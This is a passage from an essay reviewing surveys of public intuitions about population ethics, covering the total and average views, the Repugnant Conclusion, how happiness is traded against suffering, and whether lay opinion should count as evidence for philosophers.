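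Adding a very happy person to a neutral world raises both total and average happiness, so the results don't favour the total view over the average view. The higher rating in the empty world fits the average view better than the total view, because the new person's happiness becomes the average there but raises it by only about a hundred-millionth of a point in a world of 10 billion.

*Is the non-identity problem relevant to public health and policy?*, an online survey on health policy, found 135 mentions of the non-identity problem in people's written answers. In 86% of them, the fact that different people would exist made no difference to the answer, and in 10% it decided the answer. People who bring up the problem unprompted aren't typical, but their answers fit the common judgement that a woman should wait if she could have a happier child later.

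### Adding billions of happy people

Participants were much less enthusiastic about large populations. Caviola and colleagues asked 789 people to choose between two civilisations that would last for millions of years, one with ten times as many people as the other. Everyone in both civilisations was equally happy or equally unhappy. All participants also made the choice for civilisations of people with neutral lives. A rating above 4 meant a preference for the larger civilisation.

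| Sizes compared | Happy lives | Neutral lives | Unhappy lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 and 10,000 | 5.12 | 4.65 | 3.04 |
| 1 million and 10 million | 4.33 | 3.98 | 2.56 |
| 1 billion and 10 billion | 3.71 | 3.48 | 2.32 |

On the total view, 10 billion happy people are ten times as good as 1 billion, but participants on average slightly preferred 1 billion. Asked for the ideal size of a happy civilisation, they gave a median answer of 1.5 million, roughly the population of a large city. This is the clearest sign that most people don't think the largest population is the best one.

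The researchers told participants that the civilisations had several Earth-like planets and no problems with resources or overpopulation, and they excluded anyone who didn't accept this. Some participants still mentioned crowding in their comments. Something like this seems to have affected the ratings, because the column for neutral lives falls in much the same way as the column for happy lives. At every size, participants liked the larger civilisation somewhat more when its people were happy than when their lives were neutral. They may therefore think that extra happy lives are good but also dislike very large societies, either for reasons unrelated to anyone's wellbeing or because they didn't believe what they were told about the planets.

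An earlier study by Spears (2017) had the same difficulty. When everyone's life was excellent, 46% of participants ranked a larger population above a smaller one, compared with 35% when everyone's life was merely good. When everyone's life was bad, 69% thought a smaller population was better. Here too, participants' comments mentioned overpopulation.

### More people or happier people

Caviola and colleagues also tested whether extra people can make up for worse lives, as the total view implies. They asked 213 participants to compare 1,000 people at the maximum happiness of 100 with larger, less happy groups. (Another 248 participants compared unhappy groups.) They told some participants to follow their first reaction and others to think "long and hard". The table gives the ratings for happy groups. Ratings above 4 again favour the larger group.

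| Larger group | Its total happiness, relative to the smaller group | Quick answers | Reflective answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 people at 90 | 90 times | 4.79 | 5.04 |
| 100,000 people at 70 | 70 times | 3.51 | 4.21 |
| 100,000 people at 50 | 50 times | 2.71 | 3.28 |
| 1 million people at 50 | 500 times | 2.87 | 3.49 |
| 1 billion people at 50 | 500,000 times | 2.91 | 3.55 |

Participants cared far more about how happy people were than about how many there were. Among those who answered quickly, reducing happiness from 90 to 50 lowered the rating by about 2 points, while making the group 10,000 times as large raised it by only 0.2. The lives in the last row are much better than those in the Repugnant Conclusion, whose happiness would be about 1 on this scale. If people won't accept a billion lives at 50 in place of a thousand at 100, they would presumably object even more to a similar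 trade for lives at 1.

However, many people find such questions confusing. About a quarter of those recruited for this experiment got the meaning of zero wrong, even though the instructions had explained it. Of these, 96 thought it meant extreme unhappiness, so a life at 50 might have sounded mediocre to them. The researchers left them out of the main analysis, but including them gave the same pattern.

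In another experiment, 427 people compared two happy groups with equal total happiness, such as 4,000 people at happiness level 60 and 6,000 at level 40. They strongly preferred the smaller, happier group. Another 398 people compared unhappy groups with equal total suffering and preferred the larger group, in which each person suffered less. Only about a third of those who saw happy groups could work out the totals correctly, but bad arithmetic can't be the whole explanation, because participants who answered all the questions about averages and totals correctly showed the same preferences.

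People are also insensitive to large numbers in questions unrelated to population ethics. In one study, participants offered about the same amount of money to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. Hardly anyone would defend this on reflection, so the weak response to a billion extra people may also be partly a mistake. That would support Huemer, who thinks we reject the Repugnant Conclusion partly because we can't imagine such large numbers.

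Participants who reflected moved towards the total view. But the question consists of two pairs of numbers, and anyone told to think hard about it will probably start multiplying. The shift therefore may not show that people accept the view more as they think more clearly, as its defenders could say. A better test would let people think for a week, or read the arguments on both sides.

The average view fits people's beliefs even less consistently. In the last experiment, participants preferred to add suffering people to an already miserable world if this raised average happiness, but participants in the earlier experiments judged that adding an unhappy person makes the world worse.

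### Weighing happiness against suffering

On the total view, a unit of happiness exactly makes up for an equal unit of suffering. Caviola and colleagues asked 474 people how much happiness a world would need for its existence to be better than its non-existence. One group gave the share of people who would have to be happy, and the other gave the share of the time that everyone would have to be happy. The researchers described happiness as feeling like falling in love and unhappiness as feeling like torture. The average answer was about 75% in both groups.

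This may only show that torture is more intense than falling in love. So the researchers asked another 278 people about mild happiness and mild suffering, telling them the two were equally intense. The averages fell to about 62% of people and 60% of the time. The most common answer in both groups was 51%, which is what someone who holds the total view would say, and 37% of participants answered 50% or 51%, so people seem to disagree more than the averages suggest.

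People's answers also depend on whether they are asked to judge a world or to change it. In a small pilot study, 14 people imagined a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and ten others a minute of equally intense pleasure. All of them refused to press it, and all but one said that no number of people receiving pleasure would change their mind. They may have been objecting to hurting someone without permission, in which case their refusal is little evidence of which outcome they thought was better.

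### Whether these answers are evidence about ethics

Reinstein has called for better surveys, in more countries and with varied wording. Even if they confirmed all of these results, it would still be unclear whether philosophers should change their minds. The Forum commenter who worried about effects on parents also raised this question. Philosophers could move towards the public's view, or they could ignore it because the public is in a worse position to judge.

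One reason to give weight to public opinion is that philosophers routinely use intuitions as evidence. They reject the average view because it seems absurd that adding miserable people could improve a world whose existing people are even more miserable. If seeming absurd counts against a theory, it is odd to consult only a few hundred specialists, many of whom have spent years defending one side. Specialists may also be wrong about what other people find obvious. Caviola and colleagues note that moral philosophers generally consider neutrality intuitive, yet only 15% of Spears's participants took the strict asymmetric position. Anyone who argues that we should presume neutrality is true because almost everybody believes it has to explain these results.

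The case against relying on surveys is that philosophers have usually thought about a question for longer than a paid survey respondent has. They are also less likely to misread a scale, and they have checked whether their answers are consistent. Majorities have been badly wrong about morality before, as they were about slavery in Benjamin Lay's time. Arrhenius's theorem also shows that some attractive beliefs about population can't all be true, and we can't work out which one to give up by counting how many people hold each.

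Philosophers' training doesn't remove every error, though. They can't picture a trillion lives any better than other people can, and years of work on a theory may make its strange results feel normal. It seems reasonable to give more weight to anyone's intuitions about cases they can understand. Over 98% of participants in one experiment thought it made sense to ask about adding a single person, so their answers to that question are more trustworthy than their answers about billions.

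This only slightly favours MacAskill's rejection of neutrality over Alexander's refusal to accept worlds that seem terrible. The simple cases involved extremely happy people joining a world of neutral ones. The argument for the Repugnant Conclusion starts by adding people who are much less happy than those already there, which the two experiments on adding one person didn't test.

Even someone who thinks the public's intuitions prove nothing might want to know what other effective altruists believe. In a 2018 post on the EA Forum, Althaus proposed studying people's views about population to help the movement set its priorities. Members who think it takes an enormous amount of happiness to outweigh suffering might put preventing terrible futures ahead of preventing extinction, and the movement could look for a compromise between them and the rest. A commenter agreed that compromise makes sense,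 but saw no more reason for it in population ethics than in any other moral disagreement.

A compromise would still depend on knowing how many people hold each view. Researchers could learn much of this from one survey question, by telling effective altruists what bed nets, pandemic protection and extra births cost and asking how they would divide $1 million between the three. In a second version, they could set the cost of an extra birth equal to the cost of saving a life, to separate those who object to the price from those who see no value in adding people.
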